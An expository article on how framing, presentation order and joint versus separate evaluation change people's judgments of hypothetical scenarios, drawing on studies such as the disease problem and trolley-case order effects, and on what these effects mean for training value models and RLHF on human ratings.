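# How framing, order and side-by-side comparison change judgments of hypothetical scenarios

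## What does it mean for a judgment to depend on how it is asked for?

Psychologists who study judgment and decision-making often describe hypothetical scenarios, such as a medical treatment, a job candidate, a public programme or a whole future, and ask people how good each one is, what they would pay for it, or which of two they prefer. The answers depend partly on the scenario and partly on features of the question that seem irrelevant to the scenario's merits.

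A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words. An order effect is a change that comes from the sequence in which people read several scenarios, or the facts within one scenario. Judgments can also depend on whether a person sees two or more options together, which is called joint evaluation, or judges one option without seeing the others, which is called separate evaluation. An option judged better than another in joint evaluation is sometimes judged worse in separate evaluation.

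These effects are a problem for anyone who treats answers as measurements. For decades, economists have asked people what they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands, and used the answers to value environmental policies. More recently, AI developers have trained models on people's ratings and choices. A value model, for example, would be trained on human judgments to predict how good people would judge an outcome to be. If people rate possible futures to train it, the model will also learn any effects that wording or order had on their ratings.

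### Description invariance and procedure invariance

Theories of rational choice assume that a judgment does not depend on how it is asked for. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic divides this assumption into two parts. Description invariance requires that equivalent wordings of the same options get equal judgments, and procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking.

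In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, agree that they present the same problem. That person should then make the same choice under either description, even without reflecting. Their first illustration is a study of treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read how many had died by the same points: 10 and 66 for surgery, none and 78 for radiation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths.

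Nobody in that study would have defended the difference, which is why Tversky and Kahneman rank invariance among the least disputable principles of rational choice. When experiments contradicted other principles, theorists gave them up and kept a weaker theory of rationality that fitted behaviour better. They cannot give up invariance in the same way, because a theory of rational choice without it would let a change of phrasing justify a change of mind. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. This is awkward for developers of value models, who fit the models to people's answers, as they would fit a descriptive theory, and then use the models to tell better outcomes from worse.

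*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) introduces procedure invariance with an example from physical measurement. To find the heavier of two objects, one can place them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each alone on a sliding scale and compare the readings. The two methods agree because each object has a definite mass before anyone weighs it. Asking people to choose between two options resembles using the pan balance, while asking them to price or rate each option resembles using the sliding scale. With preferences, the two methods often disagree. When people rank A above B under one method but below B under the other, the result is called a preference reversal.

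Framing effects violate description invariance by definition. Order effects within a single scenario also violate it, provided that the order of the facts carries no information. Changes in verdicts caused by the order of whole scenarios violate procedure invariance instead. Differences between joint and separate evaluation are harder to classify, because a person who sees a second option learns something from it, perhaps what a typical value looks like, and it is not obviously irrational to revise a judgment in response. Someone who wants a single ranking of the options still has to decide whether to use the joint or the separate judgments.

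### Evaluation mode and response scale

Experiments on joint and separate evaluation often also change the form of the answer people give, which makes it easy to credit the result to the wrong change. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, adopt Goldstein and Einhorn's (1987) distinction between evaluation mode and response scale. Evaluation mode is whether people see the options jointly or separately. Response scale is the form of the answer, such as a choice, a price, or a rating of acceptability or happiness. The classic preference reversals, such as those between choosing a gamble and pricing it, always involve a change of scale and may also involve a change of mode.

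Bazerman, Loewenstein and White were the first to show a reversal between joint and separate evaluation. They asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave $600 to the respondent and $800 to the neighbour, and another gave $500 to each. When people saw the two together and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the $600 settlement. When people rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. The people who saw both settlements together made a choice, while those who saw them separately gave ratings, so the study alone cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

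A later study by Hsee removed the doubt by having everyone answer in the same form. Participants imagined hiring a programmer who could write in a special computer language, and gave the salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200 on average. Among those who saw only one, the candidate with the better grades got $32,700 and the experienced one $26,800. Since the form of the answer was constant, the reversal must come from whether participants saw the candidates together or separately. Most of the change was in the offers to the experienced candidate, which were $6,400 lower when participants saw only that candidate.

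Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum. Evaluation is purely separate when each person sees only one option. When the same person judges several options one after another, they remember the earlier ones and, to some extent, compare the later ones with them. A paid rater who works through hundreds of descriptions one at a time is therefore somewhere in the middle, and the order of the descriptions affects which earlier ones the rater compares each new one with.

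### How a value model learns from rated futures

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to teach a machine what people value by asking them about situations that have not happened. The algorithm generated imaginary sequences of behaviour, asked a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The paper motivates this approach with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will harm several people unless someone diverts it towards one. A person who counts only consequences and a person who holds that certain acts are forbidden will mostly label everyday situations the same way, so unusual cases are needed to tell them apart. The algorithm therefore searched for unusual cases, with a term in its objective to keep them realistic enough to interpret.

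The users in these experiments were simulated. They labelled each step using a fixed, correct reward function, so framing and order could not affect their labels. The experiments tested whether the algorithm selects informative questions, and they provide no evidence about whether people answer such questions consistently.

In an invented future J, many people are cured of a grave illness, but the world loses a treasured city. In another, S, far fewer people are cured and the world loses nothing. The letters follow Hsee and colleagues, who write J for the option that does better in joint evaluation and S for the one that does better in separate evaluation. Applying these labels to the two futures is a supposition based on evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. A number of cures is hard to judge alone, while the loss of a city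 is easy to recognize as bad.

There are two standard ways to turn answers about such futures into a model. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes both for training language models, where people judge a chatbot's replies, but the same mathematics works for futures.

The first method is regression on single ratings. People rate each future alone, say from 1 to 7, and the developers rescale the rating to a number y between 0 and 1. The model reads the description of future A and produces a score r(A), which can be any number. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the model to make the average of

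(σ(r(A)) − y(A))²

as small as possible. With squared errors, the best prediction for a future that several people have rated is the mean of their ratings.

The second method uses pairs. People see two futures and say which is better, and the model treats the choice as a matter of probability:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two futures' scores into the probability that each is chosen. If the scores are equal, each future should win half the time. A gap of about 1.1 corresponds to winning 75% of the time, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training picks the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The scores can therefore show that J beats S, and how reliably, but not whether either is any good. Bansal and colleagues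 also had to discard every pair that a rater had called equal, because this form of training can't use ties.

Regression normally uses ratings from separate evaluation, while Bradley-Terry training uses choices from joint evaluation. A developer who switches from one to the other therefore changes both the evaluation mode (separate or joint) and the response scale (ratings or choices), as the study of the quarrelling neighbours did.

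Both methods assume that each future has one score. Neither formula includes the wording of the question, the position on the screen, what the rater saw a minute earlier or, in the Bradley-Terry case, any influence of the rival future on the score. Both methods treat any scatter of answers around the score as error. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the same assumptions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for training chatbots on human judgments. RLHF assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is a fair approximation when raters understand the question alike, already hold a stable view and use an interface that does not push them toward an answer.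 Many comparisons between a plainly good reply and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions.

Collecting more answers reduces error that is equally likely to push a score up or down. But if a wording or layout pushes most raters the same way, more answers only make the model more confident in the wrong score.

### Is there a value underneath?

Whether "the wrong score" makes sense is disputed. Slovic opens his article with a joke, taken from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third. On his account, when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people form a "constructed preference" while answering, using whatever the question draws attention to, rather than looking up a preference they already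 hold. They may start from a number in the question and adjust it, go only by the most important attribute, or ignore what the options share. Because the question affects which method people use, it can also change their answer.

If Slovic is right, judgments about possible futures should depend on how they are asked for more than almost any others, because hardly anyone already has an opinion on, say, how many cures would make up for the loss of a city. The search for unusual cases that Reddy and colleagues automated leads to the questions on which people are least likely to have a settled view.

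Others hold that people have stable values even though their answers are unstable. The 1995 chapter *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* argues that, with suitable models, a person's utilities can stay constant from task to task while the stated preferences shift. On this view, the way people combine their values into an answer changes. *Preference Discovery* develops the economist Charles Plott's idea that people have stable preferences but must learn them through experience, and predicts that their choices eventually settle down. Slovic's own review offers some support for this. Reversals between choices and prices survived repeated attempts by economists to eliminate them, and disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have learned to avoid the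 penalty. The distinction hardly matters for judgments of possible futures, because nobody can live through J and then choose again.

The simple training methods can still misread people's preferences even if people have stable values. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) models a person who has a definite core preference but whose choices are subject to two kinds of noise. Response noise is error in picking the preferred option, and the paper's formula for it has the same form as Bradley-Terry. Preference noise is variation in the preference itself from one occasion to the next. In one example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person values a sum x at x^α, where α averages 0.9, which means a slight dislike of risk. With response noise alone, the person takes the gamble about 43% of the time. If α also varies uniformly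 between 0.4 and 1.4, the person takes it 53% of the time, and an observer who goes by the majority of choices will conclude that the person likes risk. This happens because an increase in α favours the gamble by more than an equal decrease harms it.

In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. They show that response times can sometimes replace that assumption. A value model trained only on choices has no response times to use, so it relies on the Bradley-Terry curve being roughly the right shape.

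*The Synthesis of Preference* takes a sensible middle position. It grants that people often construct preferences, but holds that many preferences in ordinary life are stable and that laboratory studies may exaggerate how often preferences are constructed, because their designers choose the materials with care. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise place answers on a spectrum. They are content to call it a weak preference, and to train a model on it, when someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time. They do not want a model to learn variation that depends on surface wording or the order of presentation.

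The dispute also affects what a designer of such questions should aim to do. If people have stable values, the designer should look for the way of asking that disturbs them least. But if people build their values as they answer, no way of asking is neutral. Slovic endorses the advice for this case that he, Gregory and Lichtenstein had given to economists who put prices on nature. They should think of themselves as architects who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

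## Do logically equivalent descriptions of a scenario change how people judge it?

The best-known test of framing is simpler than the lung-cancer study. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

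One group of 152 students chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read about the outcomes in terms of deaths. They chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, which had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D.

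Programmes A and C are the same, because saving 200 of the 600 means the other 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. On average, 200 people survive whichever programme the country adopts. A person can reasonably choose the sure programme because they dislike gambling with lives, or the gamble because they can't accept 400 certain deaths. But the wording alone moved the share choosing the sure programme from 72% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

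Each student read only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students who read about survivors would have switched to the gamble had they read about deaths. Experiments that show both versions to the same people find fewer switches. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 71% chose the sure programme when they read about survivors and 55% when they read about deaths. About a fifth of the participants gave different answers to the two versions. People who have just answered one version may notice that the other asks the same question, or may want to look consistent.

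### How prospect theory explains the disease problem

In standard expected utility theory, people value each outcome in itself and multiply that value by the outcome's probability, so 200 survivors are worth the same however they are described. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people actually choose, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording of the disease problem can shift. Readers told that 200 people "will be saved" start from the 600 expected deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those told that 400 "will die" start from everyone being alive and count each death as a loss.

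The theory also holds that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same goes for losses. A simple formula with this property gives a gain of x the value x^α, and a loss of x the value −λx^α, where α is below 1. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated α at 0.88 from choices between sums of money. Borrowing that figure for lives, and multiplying by the plain probabilities, gives these values:

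- **Saving 200 for certain:** 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- **A one-third chance of saving 600:** ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- **Losing 400 for certain:** −λ × 400^0.88 ≈ −195λ
- **A two-thirds chance of losing 600:** −λ × ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −186λ

The sure programme has the higher value when the outcomes are framed as gains, and the gamble has the higher value when they are framed as losses. The two programmes would tie in both frames if α were 1, so this reversal comes entirely from the curvature of the value function. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Because λ multiplies both losses, it can't affect which is worse. Loss aversion therefore doesn't contribute to the reversal in this calculation, although accounts of the disease problem often cite it as the cause.

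The full theory adds decision weights. People give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which makes a one-third chance of saving everyone less attractive and a two-thirds chance of losing everyone less frightening. Both effects strengthen the pattern the curve already produces.

Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that prospect theory has no account of error. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone with such a curve will choose the sure programme in one frame and the gamble in the other. In each frame, about a quarter of the students chose the option it didn't predict. Researchers usually test only whether the choices differ from an even split, and prospect theory passes that test easily. If they tested the choices against its prediction of 100%, they would have to reject the theory.

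### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

The disease problem changes the wording of a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one, but many framing experiments involve no risk. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth proposed the usual classification in 1998, which separates risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, from attribute framing and goal framing.

In attribute framing, people judge one thing after reading a positive or negative description of one of its qualities. They rate a treatment higher when it has an "85% survival rate" than when it has a "15% mortality rate", and they rate minced beef higher when it is "80% lean" than when it is "20% fat". Prospect theory explains little here, because there is no gamble. According to Kühberger, most researchers think that a positive label brings other positive things to mind, and a negative label other negative things. The effect shrinks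 or disappears once people can try the product, but they can't try a possible future before judging it.

Studies of goal framing test how to persuade people to do something. A leaflet might list the benefits of cancer screening or the harms that may follow from missing it, and researchers measure which version gets more people to go. The evidence that the framing matters is weak. Early meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found an effect on persuasion of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and later ones had mixed results.

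Researchers in political communication use the word "framing" more loosely. A news story may present welfare payments as help for the poor or as a burden on the budget. These descriptions emphasize different considerations, so a reader can react differently to them without being inconsistent. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied this kind of emphasis and only about 20% studied equivalent descriptions. Much of the research on "framing effects" therefore doesn't test whether judgments change when only the wording does.

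### How large are the effects?

Meta-analyses usually express the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, from 1998, covered 136 papers and 230 effects, and found an average of 0.31. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated it with more studies and a correction for publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments but not failed ones. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, but the new estimate was higher, at 0.52, and Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias.

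The most trustworthy figures come from projects that report every result. The Many Labs project, in which 36 teams ran the same experiments, found a d of 0.60 for the disease problem. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID pandemic found 0.61 on a closely related measure. The original result was about 1.05 on that measure, so the effect is real but usually much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

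Across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points, compared with 50 in the original. DeKay and colleagues later varied almost everything about the problem, including the subject matter, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

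In many recent samples, framing shifts people's choices without reversing the majority preference. In DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, Americans chose the gamble 24% of the time in the gain frame and 48% in the loss frame, so a slight majority still chose the sure option when they read about losses. The same was true in the experiment where McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions. These samples show that wording affects how many people gamble, but not that most people will gamble to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts.

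*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) tested whether the effect would persist during a real pandemic. In autumn 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans to suppose that they ran their state's pandemic policy. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and two more cautious options had the same outcomes as the original programmes. The gap between the frames was only about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Gaines calculated that the data were about three times as likely if the frames made no difference as if they did.

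The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID. It was about 14 points among those who had lost sleep over the pandemic, and slightly negative among those who had not. The groups were too small for these differences to be reliable, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if people thought more carefully when the stakes felt real. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs result.

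His wording may have contributed, because the gain version said that an option "would save 200 of those 600 people", which reminds readers of the other 400. Gaines doubts that this is the main cause, because answers in the loss frame differed most from the original ones.

The disease problem involves both morality and risk, but wording can also affect moral judgments that involve no gamble. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a separate meta-analysis, covers cases in which people judge differently depending on whether they read about good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. This category includes both risky-choice and attribute framing. Whether such effects make moral judgment unreliable is disputed and depends partly on their size.

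There is less evidence on attribute framing in general. Kühberger knows of one meta-analysis, which covered 25 studies on food and found an average d of 0.47. Positive wording strongly affected what people thought of the food (0.82) but had almost no effect on what they intended to do (0.05). If that holds beyond food, wording should matter more in studies that ask how good something is than in studies that ask people what they plan to do.

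### The order in which arguments come to mind

Query theory is meant to describe the thoughts that lead to a choice, whereas prospect theory only describes the choices, using a curve. According to query theory, people evaluate options by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what the arguments are for the sure programme and then what they are for the gamble. Recalling the first set of arguments makes the second harder to recall, so the option that people consider first ends up with the stronger case. A frame affects the choice by changing which option that is: "200 people will be saved" leads people to start with the sure programme, while "400 people will die" leads them to start with the gamble.

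Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, had people type their thoughts about the disease problem one at a time before choosing a programme. Participants then sorted their thoughts into advantages and disadvantages of each programme. Those who had read about survivors listed on average 1.2 more arguments for the sure programme than for the gamble, compared with 0.4 more among those who had read about deaths. The first group also tended to think of arguments for the sure programme earlier, though this difference was only marginally significant.

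This leaves open whether the reasons or the choice came first. People may lean towards a programme as soon as they read the question and then think of reasons for it. Experimenters can separate the two possibilities by asking people to write down their reasons for each option in the opposite order to the one the frame encourages. For example, someone who has read about lives saved would have to give reasons for the gamble first. If people's early reasons merely express a choice they have already made, reversing the order should not affect what they choose.

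Logically equivalent descriptions change people's judgments a good deal. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers. Frames modestly changed the order of people's thoughts (d = 0.34). When experimenters manipulated that order, the effect of the frame on choice fell from 0.92 to 0.39. The 0.92 isn't comparable to the 0.60 from Many Labs, because the 27 papers also cover choices between receiving money now or later and choices between products with several qualities. Within those papers, the order of thoughts seems to account for more than half of the framing effect.

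The remaining 0.39 may reflect some other process, or the instruction may come too late because people have had their first thought before they begin to write. Telling people what to think about first replaces the influence of the wording with that of the instruction, so it isn't a neutral cure for framing.

Query theory can also explain why a label affects some people and not others. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, participants chose between products, one of which included an environmental fee in its price. The researchers called the fee a "tax" for some participants and an "offset" for others. The label changed the order in which Republicans thought of arguments for and against the costlier product, but had no such effect on Democrats. An average framing effect can therefore hide the fact that the wording strongly affects one group and hardly affects another.

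### Do the descriptions mean the same thing?

All of this matters less if people understand the two versions of the disease problem differently, as the psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be, since a few of the others might survive. "400 people will die" can likewise mean at least 400. On this reading, Program A is better than exactly 200 survivors, and Program C is worse than exactly 400 deaths. The descriptions of the gambles include both possible results, which leaves less room for interpretation. People who choose A over B and D over C would then be picking the better option each time.

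Mandel found that many people do read the sure options this way. But several results suggest that this reading can't fully explain the effect. McKenzie and colleagues, who oppose the view that framing effects are irrational, note that the same pattern appears in gambles for money, where hardly anyone would take "$500" to mean "at least $500". In 2013 Simmons and Nelson added the word "exactly" to the descriptions and reported that the effect persisted, though Mandel disputed their conclusions.

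An early draft of the disease problem appeared in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, a technical report by Tversky and Kahneman (1980). Its cover story described the outcomes simply as the consequences of the programmes, while the version published a year later called them "exact scientific estimates". With the earlier, looser wording, 76% chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as gains, and 87% chose the gamble when they were described as losses. With the later wording, the figures were 72% and 78%. The groups differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if vagueness explained only a small part of the effect.

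A related objection is that the original descriptions are incomplete in different ways. Program A mentions only the 200 survivors and Program C only the 400 deaths, while the gambles mention both good and bad results. When Kühberger completed the sure option in 1995 by including both how many people would be saved and how many would not, the framing effect disappeared. Several other small studies found the same.

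DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this idea systematically in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. The descriptions of the sure option and the gamble can each include only the good side, only the bad side, or both. That gives nine versions in each frame, and so 81 ways to compare the gain frame with the loss frame. DeKay's 2026 study repeated the experiment with 1,697 adults who resembled the US population in most respects but were better educated. Each person made four choices, all in the same frame, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives his results for four of the comparisons, described in terms of the original 600 lives.

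| What the options mention | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem: one side of the sure option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| Gains: "200 saved" or "⅔ chance none saved". Losses: "400 die" or "⅓ chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
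| Gains: "400 not saved" or "⅓ chance 600 saved". Losses: "200 do not die" or "⅔ chance 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

An experimenter can triple the usual framing effect or reverse it by choosing which half of the facts to mention. Readers could work out the missing half in every case, but evidently few do. Prospect theory does not easily explain these results. It doesn't specify how people should treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved", or what they infer when a description is incomplete. It also assigns no value to an outcome of zero, so mentioning one should add nothing, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) notes. But when DeKay's gambles left out the zero and mentioned only the 600, alongside the usual sure options, the framing effect vanished. People chose the gamble 37% of the time in the gain frame and 30% of the time in the loss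 frame.

Fuzzy-trace theory proposes that people reduce numbers to a simple gist, which would explain why the framing effect disappears. The original gain frame becomes a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or none will", and the possibility that none will be saved counts against the gamble. In the loss frame, the possibility that "none will die" counts in the gamble's favour. When the description omits the zero outcome, this contrast is missing.

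The explicated valence account is simpler still, because it depends only on whether each description is good, bad or mixed. DeKay and Dou scored a description +1 if it mentioned only the good side, −1 if it mentioned only the bad side and 0 if it mentioned both. People's leaning towards the gamble should follow the gamble's score minus the sure option's score. This difference is −1 in the gain frame and +1 in the loss frame of the original problem, −2 and +2 in the third row of the table, and +2 and −2 in the fourth. The model fits the direction of the framing effect in each of these cases without reference to risk.

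It also predicts no framing effect in the second row, because all the scores there are zero. Fuzzy-trace theory makes the same prediction. But the gap was 9.9 points, far too large to be chance with 477 people in the comparison. DeKay and Dou had found a similar result two years earlier, but it was easy to doubt with only 97 people. The larger study settles that doubt, at least for American adults. DeKay suspects the earlier null results may reflect small samples, most with fewer than 100 people in the relevant conditions, though differences in country and procedure may also matter.

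So the critics' objection explains more than half of the original effect, measured in percentage points. The rest remains when each option states how many people live and how many die. Reading "200" as "at least 200" can't explain this remainder, because the description covers all 600 people.

DeKay explains the remainder by suggesting that "400 people will not be saved" may sound less terrible than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" less wonderful than "no people will die". He shrank the scores of such phrases in the sure options toward zero, and scored a fully described option as the average of its good and bad halves. The best-fitting adjustment gives the fully described sure option a score of about +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame. The model then predicts a framing effect 39% as large as the usual one, close to what he found (9.9 points is 42%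 of 23.7). DeKay did not register this version in advance, and he fitted the adjustment to the same data. But it also predicted the choices in the two earlier samples better than the rival versions of the valence account and fuzzy-trace theory.

### Is it a mistake to respond to wording?

Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because a speaker's choice between them can depend on other facts about the situation. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. For example, people are more likely to describe a cup as "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so the phrase gives a listener a clue about the cup's past, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

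A speaker's choice of description can also reveal their attitude. In an earlier study, participants playing research supervisors gave a larger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie told people about either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked them to report its record to a manager. People mentioned successes more often when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team, beyond the number itself.

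This is a convincing defence of many attribute-framing effects in everyday life. It is less convincing for experiments that assign the wording at random, because the wording then carries no information, although participants can hardly know that. McKenzie and colleagues admit that it also doesn't extend easily to the disease problem, because both programmes there appear in the same frame. A speaker who talks about survivors might be hinting at optimism, but nobody has shown why that hint would favour the sure programme over the gamble.

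Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1984 that respondents who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled and wish to be consistent, but they published no counts. Later figures are mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Frisch in which 69% and 47% of those who showed the framing effect on the disease problem agreed that they should have treated the two versions alike. In their own study of beef described as "85% lean" and "15% fat", 45% of participants rated the two descriptions differently. When the researchers pointed out that the beef was the same and let participants revise their ratings, only 15% did. Those who had shown the effect tended to call their different ratings slightly reasonable, and arguments for and against consistency had little effect on them.

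People may be defending an answer they have just given, and such a defence is weak evidence that the answer was sensible. But the fact that they defend it does undermine the claim that everyone regards framing effects as mistakes.

McKenzie and colleagues have another argument, which does apply to the disease problem. Under description invariance, a framing effect is an error because a person who ranks one option above the other, but chooses differently under the two descriptions, must go against that ranking at least once. But people may have no ranking. Suppose someone scores public programmes for health and fairness, and thinks a point of health is worth between two and three points of fairness. A programme that scores 5 for each is better than one that scores 4 for health and 6 for fairness, by 15 to 14 if health counts double and by 20 to 18 if it counts triple. Compared with a programme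 that scores 4 for health and 7.5 for fairness, however, it is worse by 15 to 15.5 if health counts double and better by 20 to 19.5 if it counts triple, so the person's values don't settle which is better. Slightly improving one of the programmes might not settle it either, whereas someone who was exactly indifferent would then prefer the improved one.

The disease problem seems designed to produce a tie, since the programmes save the same number of people on average. But the framing effect isn't confined to ties. DeKay and colleagues tested variations of the problem, including some with unequal averages, and found the effect in nearly all of them. Vague preferences could still explain this, but they would have to be vague across a wide range of differences between the options.

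If people have no preference between the two programmes, those who choose differently in the two versions have made no mistake. A survey that used only the "saved" wording would still report a clear majority for the sure programme, including some people who do not prefer it.

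## Does the order of presentation change the verdict?

Rearranging a survey's scenarios, the facts within a scenario, or the positions of options shown together can change people's answers, even when the wording stays the same. These effects have different causes. Averaging over the possible arrangements works fairly well for the positions of options, but much less well for the order of scenarios.

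### Trolley cases in different orders

Most research on the order of scenarios uses versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people towards one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing.

Early evidence that order matters was mixed. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that order changed the pattern of answers in a series of problems based on one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two series based on other dilemmas.

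Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers and two other groups. They used trolley cases, pairs about moral luck (a drunk driver who harms nobody and one who kills), and pairs about acting and failing to act (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering them your own).

Order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. Of the philosophers who had judged Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had judged Push first. The same researchers failed to replicate this result three years later.

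Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 other academics for that second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path, so nobody has to touch him.

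People who judged Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while those who had already judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, on the bad side. Order changed the ratings of the other cases less. Push averaged 5.5 when judged first and 5.2 when judged second, and Drop averaged 4.8 and 4.3. People were therefore more likely to rate Switch the same as another case when Switch came second. 45% gave Switch and Push the same rating in that order, compared with 24% when Switch came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 70% and 46%.

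### Does expertise help?

Many philosophers use their judgments about such cases as evidence for moral theories, so unstable judgments are a problem for them. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a reply called the expertise defence. On this view, experiments on laypeople give no reason to distrust trained philosophers, and it is up to the critics to test philosophers too.

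Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give the philosophers every chance to avoid order effects. They chose famous cases, and 77% of the philosophers said they already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. The researchers also told half of the participants to consider arguments on each side and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over each case, but order affected their answers as much as everyone else's.

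Order also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, and those who said they already had a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they were less affected by order. The comparison between philosophers and other academics is more conclusive, because the sample was large enough to detect even a small advantage.

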